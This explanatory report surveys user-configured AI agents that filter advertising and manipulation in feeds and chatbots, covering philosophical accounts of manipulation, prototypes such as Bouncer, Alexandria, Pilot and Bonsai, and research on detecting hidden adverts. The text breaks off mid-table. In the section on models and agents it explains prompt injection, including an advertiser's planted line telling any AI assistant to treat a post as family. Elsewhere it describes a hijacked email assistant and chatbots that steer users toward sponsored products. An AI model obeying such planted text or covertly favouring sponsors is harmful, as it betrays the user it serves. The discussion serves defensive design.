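# Local AI agents configured by their users to counter advertising and manipulative content: feasibility and trust

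## What would a personal filtering agent do?

A personal agent is software built around a language model that reads content and acts for one user, on that user's instructions. Philosophers, computer scientists and legal scholars have proposed placing such an agent between a person and the social media platforms, advertisers and political commentators that compete for that person's attention online. In the most self-reliant version, the user runs the model on a machine they own and tells it in ordinary sentences what to hide, what to check and what to buy or book. Ad blockers and spam filters already do a little of this by matching addresses, code and word patterns. A language model can attempt instructions that depend on what a post means, such as "hide anything that is trying to sell me something".

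### One hour with the agent

Suppose a woman spends an hour online with her agent running. She starts with her feed, the ranked stream of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. Some weeks ago, she wrote a short paragraph telling the agent to hide all advertising, labelled or not, to hide anything meant mainly to make her angry at strangers, and to always show her posts from her family. The agent reads each post before she does. It hides a video in which a fitness coach praises a protein powder without disclosing that the manufacturer paid for the praise. This is native advertising, paid content made to look like the ordinary content around it. The agent keeps a furious post from her sister about a hospital closure. It also hides a colleague's warm recommendation of a novel because the post reads like a promotion. This is a false positive, an item the filter hides or flags although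 the user would have wanted it left alone.

Then she plays a political podcast. The host says that violent crime in the city has doubled under the current mayor, and that the mayor does not care. The agent works from a transcript and treats the two statements separately. It checks the crime claim against police figures and shows her a short note with a link. It labels the statement that the mayor does not care as opinion and takes no further action on it.

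Finally, she needs a vacuum cleaner. The shop's page puts sponsored models at the top and shows a countdown clock beside the price. The agent compares prices for the same machine at three other shops, reads the return terms, adds the machine to the basket at the cheapest shop, and waits for her to approve the payment.

Filtering, checking and acting have different requirements. A filter has to get through hundreds of posts quickly, and its mistakes are hard to notice because the user never sees the posts it removes. Checking can take longer but needs sources outside the model, which the user can open to verify the result. Acting requires passwords and a means of payment, so an error can cost money or expose private data. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of an e-mail-sorting assistant that an attacker could hijack to forward every private message to a third party. Making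 the agent ask permission before each step reduces the danger but also gives up much of the benefit of automation.

### How a feed chooses what to show

Most large feeds earn their money from advertising. According to *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Lazar, 2024), their owners typically seek a return by maximising the time people spend on the platform, because that time supports adverts targeted with data about users' behaviour.

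Platforms usually rank posts in three steps, according to Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who argue for replacing today's recommender systems with language models. First, the platform's software retrieves candidate posts using quick, rough rules. Then a heavier model scores each candidate, usually by a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do with it, together with survey-based signals of quality and the output of classifiers that detect rule-breaking. Finally, the software reorders the list for secondary aims such as variety.

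The weights strongly affect which posts a user sees first. In a simplified score with invented numbers, a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insulting political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, so it ranks above the photo. The company picks the weights, and the user can do little to change them.

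Lazar, Thorburn and their colleagues connect this to a distinction between revealed preferences, which people show by what they click on, and considered preferences, which they would act on if they had adequate information, better options and enough self-control. For example, many users complain about outrage online but engage with it anyway. A system that learns from behaviour detects only the engagement, but users can tell an agent that takes written instructions that they want less outrage.

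None of this proves that feeds do great damage. The evidence that recommender systems contribute to online pathologies is mixed, according to the same paper, and targeted adverts get very low click-through rates. Control over what a person sees is a better argument for a personal filter than any measured harm.

### Models, agents, and three separate properties

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers then train it further on examples of helpful answers and on ratings of its output. It becomes an agent when software lets it call other programs, such as a browser or a calculator, read the results and choose the next step.

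The model has no memory beyond the text in its input, so to follow its user's wishes, an agent must store them and add them to that input each time it reads a post or page. This creates a weakness, because language models do not cleanly separate commands from data. In prompt injection, an agent follows text in a page or message as an instruction, against its user's interest. For example, an advertiser could try adding a line that tells any AI assistant to treat the post as a message from family.

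Proposals for personal agents often run together three properties that can come apart:

- A *local* model runs on hardware its user controls, so that its inputs need not leave that hardware.
- An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, anyone can download and run, usually without the training data or training code.
- A *user-configured* agent follows instructions that the user wrote and can change.

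A phone maker can install a model on its handsets and keep the weights secret, so the model is local but closed. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server sends their reading habits to that server. Users may be able to give a company's hosted chatbot custom instructions while the company controls everything else about it. An app can bundle a local, open-weight model with filtering rules that the app's vendor wrote.

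Running the agent locally helps protect the user's privacy. Open weights help keep the model available and unchanged, since a company cannot retire or alter the copy on a user's disk. Configuration determines whose wishes the agent is supposed to follow. A model could have all three properties and still have a bias from its training that its user doesn't know about.

### What counts as manipulation

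The woman in the example asked the agent to hide posts designed to make her angry at strangers. If she had written "hide anything manipulative", the agent would have needed a definition. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement rather than by giving reasons. Philosophers disagree about how to make that precise, and filters built on different definitions will hide different things.

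*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats secrecy as central to online manipulation, which it defines as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The coach's protein-powder video fits this definition well. On this view, labelling the video as paid would be mostly sufficient, because a viewer who knows about the payment can weigh it like any other fact.

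Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. In one counterexample, Zaire, a marketing professional, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, understands that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her, but still comes away more resentful. Klenk proposes that a person acts manipulatively when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls this disregard "indifference" instead of "carelessness", because manipulators can plan with great care.

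If Klenk is right, labelling will often fail, and the agent will have to hide or rewrite the item. Zaire already had all the information a label could give her. But the definition depends on what the sender cared about, and the agent sees only the post, so it would have to guess at motives. The definition is also broad enough to include parents who steer small children without explaining themselves, which Klenk suspects is often permissible, so a filter that applied it strictly would produce many false positives.

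The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes other accounts of manipulation. One family of views treats it as trickery that gets the target to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. An agent applying this test to the sister's post would have to decide whether fury is a fitting response to a hospital closure. Other views treat pressure short of coercion as manipulation, and the standard examples are nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The shop's countdown clock is this kind of pressure, and it is also trickery if the deadline is fake.

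The philosophers and economists in the entry disagree sharply about advertising. John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire", while Robert Arrington argued that it very rarely manipulates anyone. An agent told to remove "manipulative advertising" would hide nearly all adverts if its model followed Galbraith's view and hardly any if it followed Arrington's, and the user would have no obvious way to tell which view it followed.

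Anne Barnhill, whom the entry cites, offers a practical way round this. She argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. A user could therefore give the filter rules such as "no undisclosed payment, no countdown clocks, no appeals to guilt" and leave out the word "manipulation". The filter would then miss any tactic that nobody thought to list.

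Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation have to choose a definition of it, and their choice affects their results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. A good score under that definition would be little evidence that a model could spare Zaire the baby adverts.

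### From software agents to agent advocates

People wanted software like this long before language models made it possible. In the 1990s, Pattie Maes and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built agents that watched how a user handled e-mail and news, then offered to take over some of the sorting. Ad blockers, which spread in the following decade, reached far more people. They rely on shared lists of addresses and page elements, so they can stop an advert from an advertising server but generally miss an endorsement the fitness coach speaks aloud.

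A later proposal, "middleware", would let independent companies rank a platform's content on the user's behalf. Lazar and colleagues associate it with a 2021 article by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, and report that adoption has largely stalled, though custom feeds on the social network Bluesky are a partial exception. Conventional ranking needs records of what millions of users do. Platforms hold those records and refuse to share them, citing competition and data-protection law.

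Language models seemed to offer a way past that obstacle. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar described "attention guardians", agents that would choose and filter content for a single person. A conventional recommender infers what a post is about and who might want it from many users' behaviour, whereas a guardian could read the post itself. It could learn its user's values, including what the user would like to want, by discussing them with the user. It would not need a continuing supply of other people's data, and no platform would have to own it. Lazar accepted that guardians could be modestly paternalistic if they were open about it.

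Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) turned this into a political argument in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They distinguish platform agents, which a platform company controls and which serve its interests, from agent advocates, which the user controls and which serve only the user. They expect platform agents to dominate by default, since the platforms already have the users and the data, and need to recover billions in AI investment. A platform agent would have the kind of information about its user that a close friend has, and could favour the company's own products or those of paying vendors while the user did less and less independent checking.

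Their analysis places any intermediary on three scales. The first is whether it represents one party, as a lawyer does, or goes back and forth between parties, as a matchmaker does. The second is whether it advances its principal's interests or somebody else's. The third is how much it shapes the relationship, from passing messages along neutrally to deciding what can happen within it. On this analysis, today's platforms are self-interested go-betweens that shape nearly everything. An advocate would be a representative working for its user. But a filtering agent is still close to the platform it replaces on the third scale, because whatever it hides more or less ceases to exist for its user, even if it filters in the user's interest.

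The paper's remedies are mostly for governments and standards bodies:

- Governments would fund open models and affordable computing power, because companies that now release open weights may stop, or may forbid uses that hurt their platforms.
- Competition regulators would prevent platforms from blocking users' agents, and data-portability rules would let people change provider.
- Agents would carry credentials, speak open protocols and settle transactions through clearinghouses that watch for fraud and collusion.

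Kapoor and colleagues describe ensuring an agent's loyalty as "far from solved", and concede that a company selling advocates would face the same commercial pressure as a platform. Earlier efforts to decentralise digital technology often failed, but they argue that language model agents have better odds because an agent can gather content from many services, which weakens the network effects that keep people where they are. This is a fair reply to the history of failed alternatives, but it does little to solve the loyalty problem. A credential wouldn't solve it either, since it could only certify that an agent behaves well.

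They also concede that advocates powered by open models on the user's own device were "likely to be technically infeasible for some time". Lazar's paper with Thorburn, from the same year, was more hopeful, calling it plausible that consumer devices could run the most capable models of mid-2025 within two years. By February 2026, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) had declared user-controlled agents already feasible in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*. Two of them work at Huawei, which makes phones, and their proposed design divides the work between the device and the cloud, so their claim does not establish that a fully local agent is practical.

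### What has to be true

For the woman's hour to go as described, the design has to be right about five things.

1. The agent can reach the content. Lazar expected the major platforms to restrict agents that browse on a user's behalf, and thought open networks such as Mastodon a more promising place to begin.
2. It can judge what it reads. It has to tell the coach's paid enthusiasm from the colleague's real enthusiasm, and a factual claim from an opinion, often enough that she does not miss what it removes.
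3. It can run on hardware she can afford, at the speed she scrolls. This pulls against good judgement, since larger models tend to judge better and need more memory.
4. It stays loyal, although somebody else trained the model and strangers write most of what it reads.
5. She configures it well. Only a small minority of users touch the controls that platforms already provide, according to Lazar and colleagues, and Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents. Most users would probably start from instructions that somebody else wrote.

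## How does a filter written by its user work?

Bouncer, a browser extension and iPhone app from the company Imbue, is a working example of a filter that users write themselves. It filters only the X (formerly Twitter) feed. The user types phrases such as "crypto", "engagement bait" or "rage politics", and Bouncer hides the posts that a language model matches to them. Academic researchers have built more ambitious systems that reorder a feed, or assemble a new one, from what a user says they want. These systems are prototypes, but unlike Bouncer, most of them have published tests with people.

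### From a new post to a hidden one

Imbue sets out the steps in the code repository for Imbue's *Bouncer*:

1. The extension watches the page for new posts, using a browser feature called a MutationObserver that notifies a program whenever part of a page changes.
2. It extracts the post's text, images and metadata.
3. It puts the post in a queue and sends it to a language model along with the user's phrases.
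4. The model returns a matching category, if there is one, and a reason.
5. If the post matches, the extension fades it out and adds it to a list. The user can open the list to see what has gone and why.
6. The extension stores the result, so that the same post does not need a second run of the model when it turns up again.

The model receives the post and the user's phrases, but little other information about the user. A phrase such as "anything promotional" could easily match the colleague's praise of a novel in the earlier example, because these steps don't provide any information that the colleague has no stake in the book.

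The user chooses where the model runs, and the default is Imbue's computers. Imbue's launch announcement, *Bouncer* (2026), lists the default model as Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. Users can also send posts to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with their own account key.

The repository for Imbue's *Bouncer* lists three local models for people who want the posts to stay on their own machine. All three are Qwen models with about 4 billion parameters, and they run inside the browser on the computer's graphics processor. The November 2026 store listing instead names Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, for the on-device mode. A separate model flags AI-written posts. Because the private and default versions of Bouncer use different models, the same phrase may hide different posts in each. Imbue gives no figures for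 how much accuracy a user loses by running the filter locally.

### Does the feed itself improve?

Bouncer can only remove posts, but Imbue claims that using it also leads X's ranking system to send fewer posts of the kinds it removes, because the system detects that the user has stopped looking at them. Imbue calls this "healing" the feed. The company gives the time this takes as "a day or two" in its announcement and "within hours" in its store listing.

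This is plausible, since a ranking system that learns from behaviour should respond when the behaviour changes. But Imbue reports no measurement of it, and nobody else seems to have measured it on X.

The nearest evidence comes from TikTok. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) trained an account to receive cooking videos and cloned it onto six devices. On two devices the account kept watching every cooking video, on two it signalled disinterest implicitly, through its behaviour, and on two it did so explicitly. The study then counted the cooking videos among the next 200 on each device. They made up 30.5% of the feed where the account kept watching them and 16% where it signalled disinterest implicitly. Where it signalled disinterest explicitly, their share fell to about the level of an account with no personalisation.

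That is a big response to a change in behaviour alone, though it still left plenty of cooking content. The result may not carry over to Bouncer, because a platform can easily track cooking as a topic but probably not "arrogance", one of Imbue's suggested phrases. X may also treat a post that an extension removed differently from one that the user scrolled past. A proper test would run matched X accounts with and without Bouncer and count the unwanted posts that arrive *before* filtering.

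### Reordering instead of hiding

Some posts are only slightly unwanted. Alexandria, another browser extension for X, moves posts up or down according to values that the user picks from a list. To make the list, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (*Alexandria*, 2025) started with six published sets of values, including a classic psychological survey and a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped values that a model could not detect in a single post and merged those that overlapped, which left 78, including "Wisdom", "Honest" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots". The user can give each value a weight from −1 to 1.

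When the user opens X, the extension quietly scrolls ahead and collects about 70 posts. It sends them to the researchers' server, where the language model GPT-4o-mini rates each post on every value the user has activated: 0 if the value is absent, 1 if it is weakly present, 2 if it is strongly present. The post's score is the sum of these ratings multiplied by the user's weights:

$$s_i = \sum_{v} r_{i,v}\, w_v$$

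Here $r_{i,v}$ is the rating of post $i$ on value $v$, and $w_v$ is the user's weight for that value. Suppose a user sets "Wisdom" to +0.8 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" to −0.5. A thoughtful but slightly self-promotional post, rated 2 for wisdom and 1 for spam, scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. Plain spam, rated 0 for wisdom and 2 for spam, scores −1 and ranks lower. The whole process takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X to deliver enough posts.

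Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who tried the extension, and 10 preferred the full library of 78 values to a single set. They then ran an experiment with 257 people, 44 with the full library and the rest with one set each. People with the full library seemed to choose values more precisely. They gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.07, compared with 0.50 among people who had only the set containing it, perhaps because "Tolerance" or "Broadminded" came closer to what they meant.

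Both studies compared one menu of values with another, and neither tested whether people prefer the reordered feed to X's own. X still picks the 70 posts, so Alexandria can only reorder what an engagement-driven system has already selected. In the interviews, participants who had marked posts "Not interested" on a platform said the effect didn't last, which is a small point against the idea of a healed feed.

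*iAgent* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also sits between a recommender and its user, but takes instructions in ordinary language instead of weights. It interprets the instruction, looks up extra information with outside tools, reorders the recommender's list and checks its own output. A further version keeps a memory of one person's feedback, so that less active users don't get recommendations shaped mainly by the habits of heavy users. This version beat the best earlier methods by an average of 16.6% across several measures of ranking quality, on four datasets built from Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp.

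This result comes from a test quite unlike a social feed. The agent ranked lists of ten candidate items, and no live users took part. A language model wrote the "user instructions" from people's reviews, and these are likely to be clearer than what a tired person would type on a phone. Xu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant items as stand-ins for adverts, but these are much easier to spot than adverts targeted at the user.

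### Building a feed from scratch

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) builds feeds for Bluesky, which lets outside software supply a whole feed, so the user does not have to start from somebody else's ranking. The system works in four stages. First, the user describes the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit, all of which the user can edit. The system then fetches recent posts from the chosen sources. Next, a model (GPT-4o in the prototype) scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's list, and the system drops any post that scores 0. Finally, it orders the rest by the user's chosen mix of relevance, recency and popularity.

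Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They found new material and felt more in control, but said that building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Academics presumably mind writing specifications less than most people do. The researchers also had seven annotators compare 420 posts from 14 of the feeds with what the users had asked for. The results were decent for a prototype. The annotators rated 70% of the posts as relevant or better and 16% as not relevant, but judged that 7% were posts the user had asked not to see.

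Pilot, also built on Bluesky, uses a language model to tag posts with topics and propose rules, which the user accepts or rejects. An ordinary program, not the model, then applies the accepted filters and weights to rank the posts, so the same rules and posts always produce the same feed. The user can trace a missing post back to the rule that removed it and undo that rule.

In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) watched seven people use an early version and then had ten people compare three interfaces of increasing complexity. The simplest had a few preference buttons on each post. The middle one added keyword and author filters, plain-language requests and a visible list of rules. The most complex added matching by meaning, numerical weights, explanations and a history of changes.

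More controls did not reliably mean more effort. Four people found a simpler interface more demanding, because most of the work came from fixing what had gone wrong. Eight of the ten trusted the simplest interface to interpret them correctly, six trusted the middle one and nine the richest. With ten people this is only suggestive, but one explanation, based on the interviews, is that the middle interface showed users the rules they had made without showing how those rules affected the feed. When people had all the controls, they used filters for content they wanted removed entirely, weights for content they wanted more or less of, and buttons for small corrections while reading.

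All of these systems assume that people can describe what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people mostly can't do this unprompted, a problem it calls the "articulation gap". One participant asked for news about "my community" and specified northeast Ohio only when a chatbot asked which community. The chatbot's interview covers the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone, and ends with a detailed written specification.

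In the experiment, 400 people each wrote a description of a feed. About half then went through the interview. The others received written advice on what to cover and tried again on their own. Everyone then compared the feeds from their first and second descriptions without knowing which was which.

| | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
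| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants who were interviewed liked 56% of the posts in their second feed, up from 50% in the first, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. The written advice made no significant difference, so the improvement apparently came from the back-and-forth of the interview.

These gains are modest. Many of the people who preferred their first attempt found the interview feed repetitive or too narrow. A long specification can rule out nearly everything available, especially in this experiment, where the system drew on a fixed stock of at most 20,000 posts. Still, this is the best evidence that an agent can help its user configure it well, which was the last requirement in the previous section. Most people will not write a good filter on the first try, but many can answer an agent's questions about what it should do.

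### What each way of stating a preference loses

Someone who wants to see less political outrage could list words to block, describe the unwanted posts in a sentence, give examples of them, or lower a value on a scale.

Keyword filters are fast and predictable, but they match words rather than meanings. A participant in Pilot's first study wanted less politics, could not find words that captured it, and demoted particular authors instead. Another, in the second study, excluded a dietary term and emptied their feed, because the filter also removed useful posts that mentioned the word. Switching the same rule to match by meaning restored the feed. Sometimes no suitable keyword exists, as a participant who wanted opinion pieces explained, "No one's going to officially say the word op-ed".

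A sentence such as "hide posts meant to make me angry about politics" gets closer to what the user wants, but the model still has to decide which posts it covers, such as whether to hide a sister's furious post about a hospital closure. The user learns of the decision only afterwards, if at all, and a different model might decide differently. Rules of this kind also apply to only one post at a time. Six of the ten people in Pilot's second study wanted more variety or balance across the whole feed and had no way to ask for it directly.

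Pointing at a post takes the least effort, but it doesn't record the user's reason. Seven of those ten people saw the system misinterpret their reasons. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they could not read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Bouncer has a sensible partial fix. When a user clicks the bin icon on a post, it suggests three reasons why the post might be annoying, and the user picks one, which turns the example into a rule the user has at least seen.

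Scales let users ask for "somewhat less" of something, which a rule that hides posts cannot do. But users can adjust only what is on the list. People using Alexandria's single sets of values asked for "great wealth accumulation" and "queerness", and neither was in the full library. The numbers are also hard to choose. One of Pilot's users called setting weights "very, very random", while another missed them once they were gone, because using the plus and minus buttons was less pressure than finding the right word.

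*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) directly compares three of these approaches. In the experiment, 37 non-programmers made personal filters by labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model. Prompting worked best, but people preferred different methods in different contexts and had trouble improving their filters with all of them. Some resorted to mixing methods, such as pasting examples into their prompts. This fits what happened with Pilot. A plain-language description is a good place to start, and examples are most useful for correcting it.

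### How many of the hidden posts should have stayed?

Even a filter that understands its instructions will make mistakes, and the number of mistakes depends heavily on how common unwanted posts are. For example, a user might scroll past 500 posts a day, of which 5% are unwanted, using a filter that catches 90% of the unwanted posts and wrongly hides 5% of the others.

The filter catches about 22 of the 25 unwanted posts. It also wrongly hides 5% of the 475 posts the user would have wanted left alone, which is about 24. So it hides about 46 posts a day, and just over half of them should have stayed. The false positives outnumber the correct removals because there are nineteen times as many acceptable posts as unwanted ones.

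Changing either the error rate or the makeup of the feed changes the picture completely. In each of these cases the filter still catches 90% of what the user doesn't want:

| Unwanted share of feed | Acceptable posts wrongly hidden | Rightly hidden per day | Wrongly hidden per day | Share of hidden posts that should have stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22.5 | 23.8 | 51% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 22.5 | 0.5 | 2% |
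| 30% | 5% | 135 | 17.5 | 11% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 11.3 | 24.4 | 68% |

With an error rate of 0.1%, the user loses about one good post every two days, which most people would accept. With an error rate of 5%, the filter is tolerable for someone whose feed is 30% junk and poor for someone whose feed is already decent. This complicates Imbue's claim about healing, because if X does respond by sending fewer unwanted posts, the filter has less to catch but makes about as many mistakes as before. At the same 5% error rate, if the unwanted share of the feed halves from 5% to 2.5%, about two-thirds of the posts the filter hides should have stayed.

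Adding phrases also increases the share of acceptable posts that the filter wrongly hides. If each of ten phrases wrongly hides a different 0.5% of acceptable posts, the filter hides 5% of them in total.

Imbue has given no error rate for Bouncer, so we can't tell how close it gets to 0.1%. When Kolluri and colleagues compared Alexandria's ratings with the average judgement of five people, the model was right about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 69% to 100% depending on the value. We can't use this figure to estimate how many posts Bouncer wrongly hides, because it combines misses with false alarms and because "Restraint" is vaguer than "crypto". The model's ratings were closer to the average than a typical annotator's were. But if people disagree this much about what a post expresses, the ratings of a model that matches the average will still often differ from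 its own user's.

A filter can limit the damage from its mistakes by hiding only the clearest matches, though it then lets more unwanted posts through. Pilot does a version of this. Its rules that exclude posts by meaning need a closer match than its rules that include or promote them, because users can see a post that a rule wrongly let in but not one that a rule wrongly removed. Alternatively, the filter can move doubtful posts down instead of hiding them, as Alexandria does, so that users can still see a post it misjudged.

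The user also needs a list of what the filter removed. Six of the ten people in Pilot's second study noticed problems by reading their feed, but nobody can spot a missing post that way. With a list, even a quick check works well. If half of the hidden posts should have stayed, a user who looks at 20 of them will find about 10 mistakes, and if the list gives the phrase that caused each removal, they will know which phrase to fix. At a 0.1% error rate, they will usually find no mistakes and can check less often.

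Bouncer has such a list, with a reason for each post and a button to restore it. Reading the list means seeing some of the posts the user wanted to avoid, and people may not open it often. Seven of the people who tried Pilot expected to look at their stored preferences only every week or two. They were more enthusiastic about summaries, such as the proportion of posts their rules were hiding. One of them noticed that a filter had matched nothing, and said that without this information "you just start piling on filters".

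## Can it recognise advertising and manipulation?

How many mistakes a filter makes depends a lot on what the user asked it to find. If an advert comes from an advertising company's server, a program can recognise it by the server's address alone. But a paid recommendation can match a sincere one word for word, and then even an excellent model can't tell them apart from the text.

### Adverts that carry a mark

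An ordinary ad blocker removes adverts without reading them. When a browser opens a page, it sends separate requests for the text, pictures and scripts, often to dozens of servers. The blocker compares the address of each request with a shared list of rules, which volunteers mostly maintain, and cancels any request that matches. Other rules hide parts of the page, such as a box that the site's code names as an advertising slot. This takes very little computing power and rarely removes anything the user wanted, since servers set up to deliver adverts deliver little else. A language model would use more computing power here for little benefit, so it would make sense for an agent to keep the lists and use the model on whatever gets past them.

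Sponsored posts in a feed get past rules that block by address, because they come from the platform's own servers in the same format as other posts. But they usually have a label, since many jurisdictions require advertisers to disclose that they have paid. A platform can scramble the code behind the word "Sponsored" so that a rule searching for it finds nothing, but people still have to be able to read the word on the screen. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed blockers that look for the disclosure on the finished page, as a person would. A current model that reads images can attempt this without special code for each site. Some publishers use fine print or low contrast to make their labels as inconspicuous as they can, as *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) points out, but these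 techniques work better on people than on software.

Video and podcast companies can stitch adverts into the programme on their own servers, which leaves no separate address or page element for the agent to recognise. The agent then has to work from the content, such as a sudden change in the sound or picture, or a sales pitch in the transcript. It can also use timestamps from other viewers, but these go wrong if the company inserts adverts of different lengths for different people. Sponsor messages that a host reads aloud pose a similar problem. Heineking and colleagues describe earlier projects that looked for them in transcripts. One used a small language model trained on podcasts, and another prompted GPT-4o about YouTube videos. These messages are easy to detect when the host says "this episode is brought to you by", but harder as the pitch blends into the conversation.

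### Payment that nobody mentions

The imaginary agent in the opening example caught the fitness coach's undisclosed advert, but a real one might well miss it. Some hidden adverts contain clues, such as a discount code, a link that tracks purchases, or a phrase that a dozen other accounts used in the same week. If the coach avoids all of these and describes the protein powder in their own words, the video contains no evidence of payment. The agent could search elsewhere, perhaps on the manufacturer's list of brand ambassadors, but it will often find nothing.

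Instead of trying to detect payment, the user could have the agent hide all praise of products by accounts with large followings. This rule depends only on things the agent can see. It would catch the coach and probably spare the colleague who recommended a novel, but it would also hide praise from every honest reviewer with a large following, which some users would accept.

### Adverts in chatbots in late 2026

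People who ask chatbots for product advice now see adverts there too. OpenAI started testing them in the United States in February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go tiers. By 31 August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by late October the programme covered 89 countries. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google had extended adverts in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and now also showed them in answers to follow-up questions in the United States. On 5 December, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reported that Google was preparing adverts for private chats with its assistant Gemini. Anthropic has instead advertised its chatbot, Claude, as free of adverts.

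So far, ChatGPT's adverts are closer to sponsored posts than to native advertising. The rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) require every advert to be labelled, to sit apart from the answer and not to influence it, and they bar adverts near topics such as health or politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate software that finds and checks candidate adverts and runs an auction. A different model then writes a neutral introduction to the winning advert.

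A filter can use this separation. According to AI Beat's (2026) summary of someone's reverse-engineering, the adverts travel in the same data stream as the answer, so blocking the address would also block ChatGPT. But each advert arrives as a distinct type of object, so a program reading the stream could drop those objects without interpreting their text.

Adverts may not stay this easy to recognise. OpenAI says it will explore letting businesses interact with users "in more native ways", though it promises that answers will always be independent. The Next Web (2026) described a planned format in which the advert is a conversation that imitates the chat around it. An agent can still hide such an advert if it remains labelled.

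European law may provide another source of evidence. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, notes that in August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The act requires such services to keep a public, searchable record of the adverts they show. An agent could check a suspicious product against such a record, but it would find only adverts that the company had declared.

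### Finding an advert inside an answer

Researchers have been preparing for chatbots that write adverts into their answers. *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) warned that this could happen and found no published research on it. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) collected 11,303 answers from two chatbots, had GPT-4 insert adverts into 6,401 of them, and trained small language models to detect the adverts reliably. They also found a source of false positives that would be hard to remove. Chatbots sometimes copy promotional wording from a brand's website, so an answer can sound like an advert when nobody has paid for it.

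In 2025 the Touché evaluation campaign held a competition with two tasks. One was to answer a question while including an advert that readers would struggle to notice, and the other was to detect such adverts. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) describes how one team developed its advert writer and its detector against each other.

Heineking and colleagues then tested what happens when advertisers change their style. They trained seven classifiers on part of the competition's dataset of 44,727 chatbot answers, of which 13,996 contained an inserted advert. They had language models rewrite the test adverts in four styles. Each style was either overt or covert, and either appealed to emotion or gave facts. They repeated the test with newer models rewriting the adverts.

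The table compares the original test adverts with covert, factual adverts written by newer models, which were hardest for most of the classifiers to detect. The false-positive column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Original adverts found | Covert, factual adverts found | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, judging each token | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
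| BERT, judging each token | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% | 1.6% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| Random forest (word patterns, no language model) | 91.4% | 43.0% | 5.3% |

The random forest is a lightweight classifier that would run on any device, but a change of style cut its detection rate by more than half. The best version of ModernBERT, a small language model released for this kind of labelling, hardly got worse. It judges each token in the context of the whole answer, so it can detect when an enthusiastic adjective describes a named product. Its false-positive rate of 0.2% is close to the level at which, in the earlier calculation, a filter does its user very little harm.

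Removing an advert is harder than detecting it. Heineking and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could mark exactly where the product, the advertiser and the rest of the advert began and ended. ModernBERT got 82% of these right on the original adverts and 69% on the covert, factual ones generated by newer models. An agent would therefore often detect an advert in an answer without identifying exactly which words to cut. It could warn the user, or rewrite the paragraph and risk losing something useful.

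All of these adverts were artificial, and a language model inserted each one into an existing answer. A detector may therefore be responding partly to the break between the advert and the text around it. Economists and computer scientists have proposed auctions in which advertisers pay to shift the probability of each token as the model writes, which would leave no separate passage to find. Heineking and colleagues list this kind of advertising as future work.

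### Steering without an advert to remove

A chatbot can also favour a sponsor by how it describes the other products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The software had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored".

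| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
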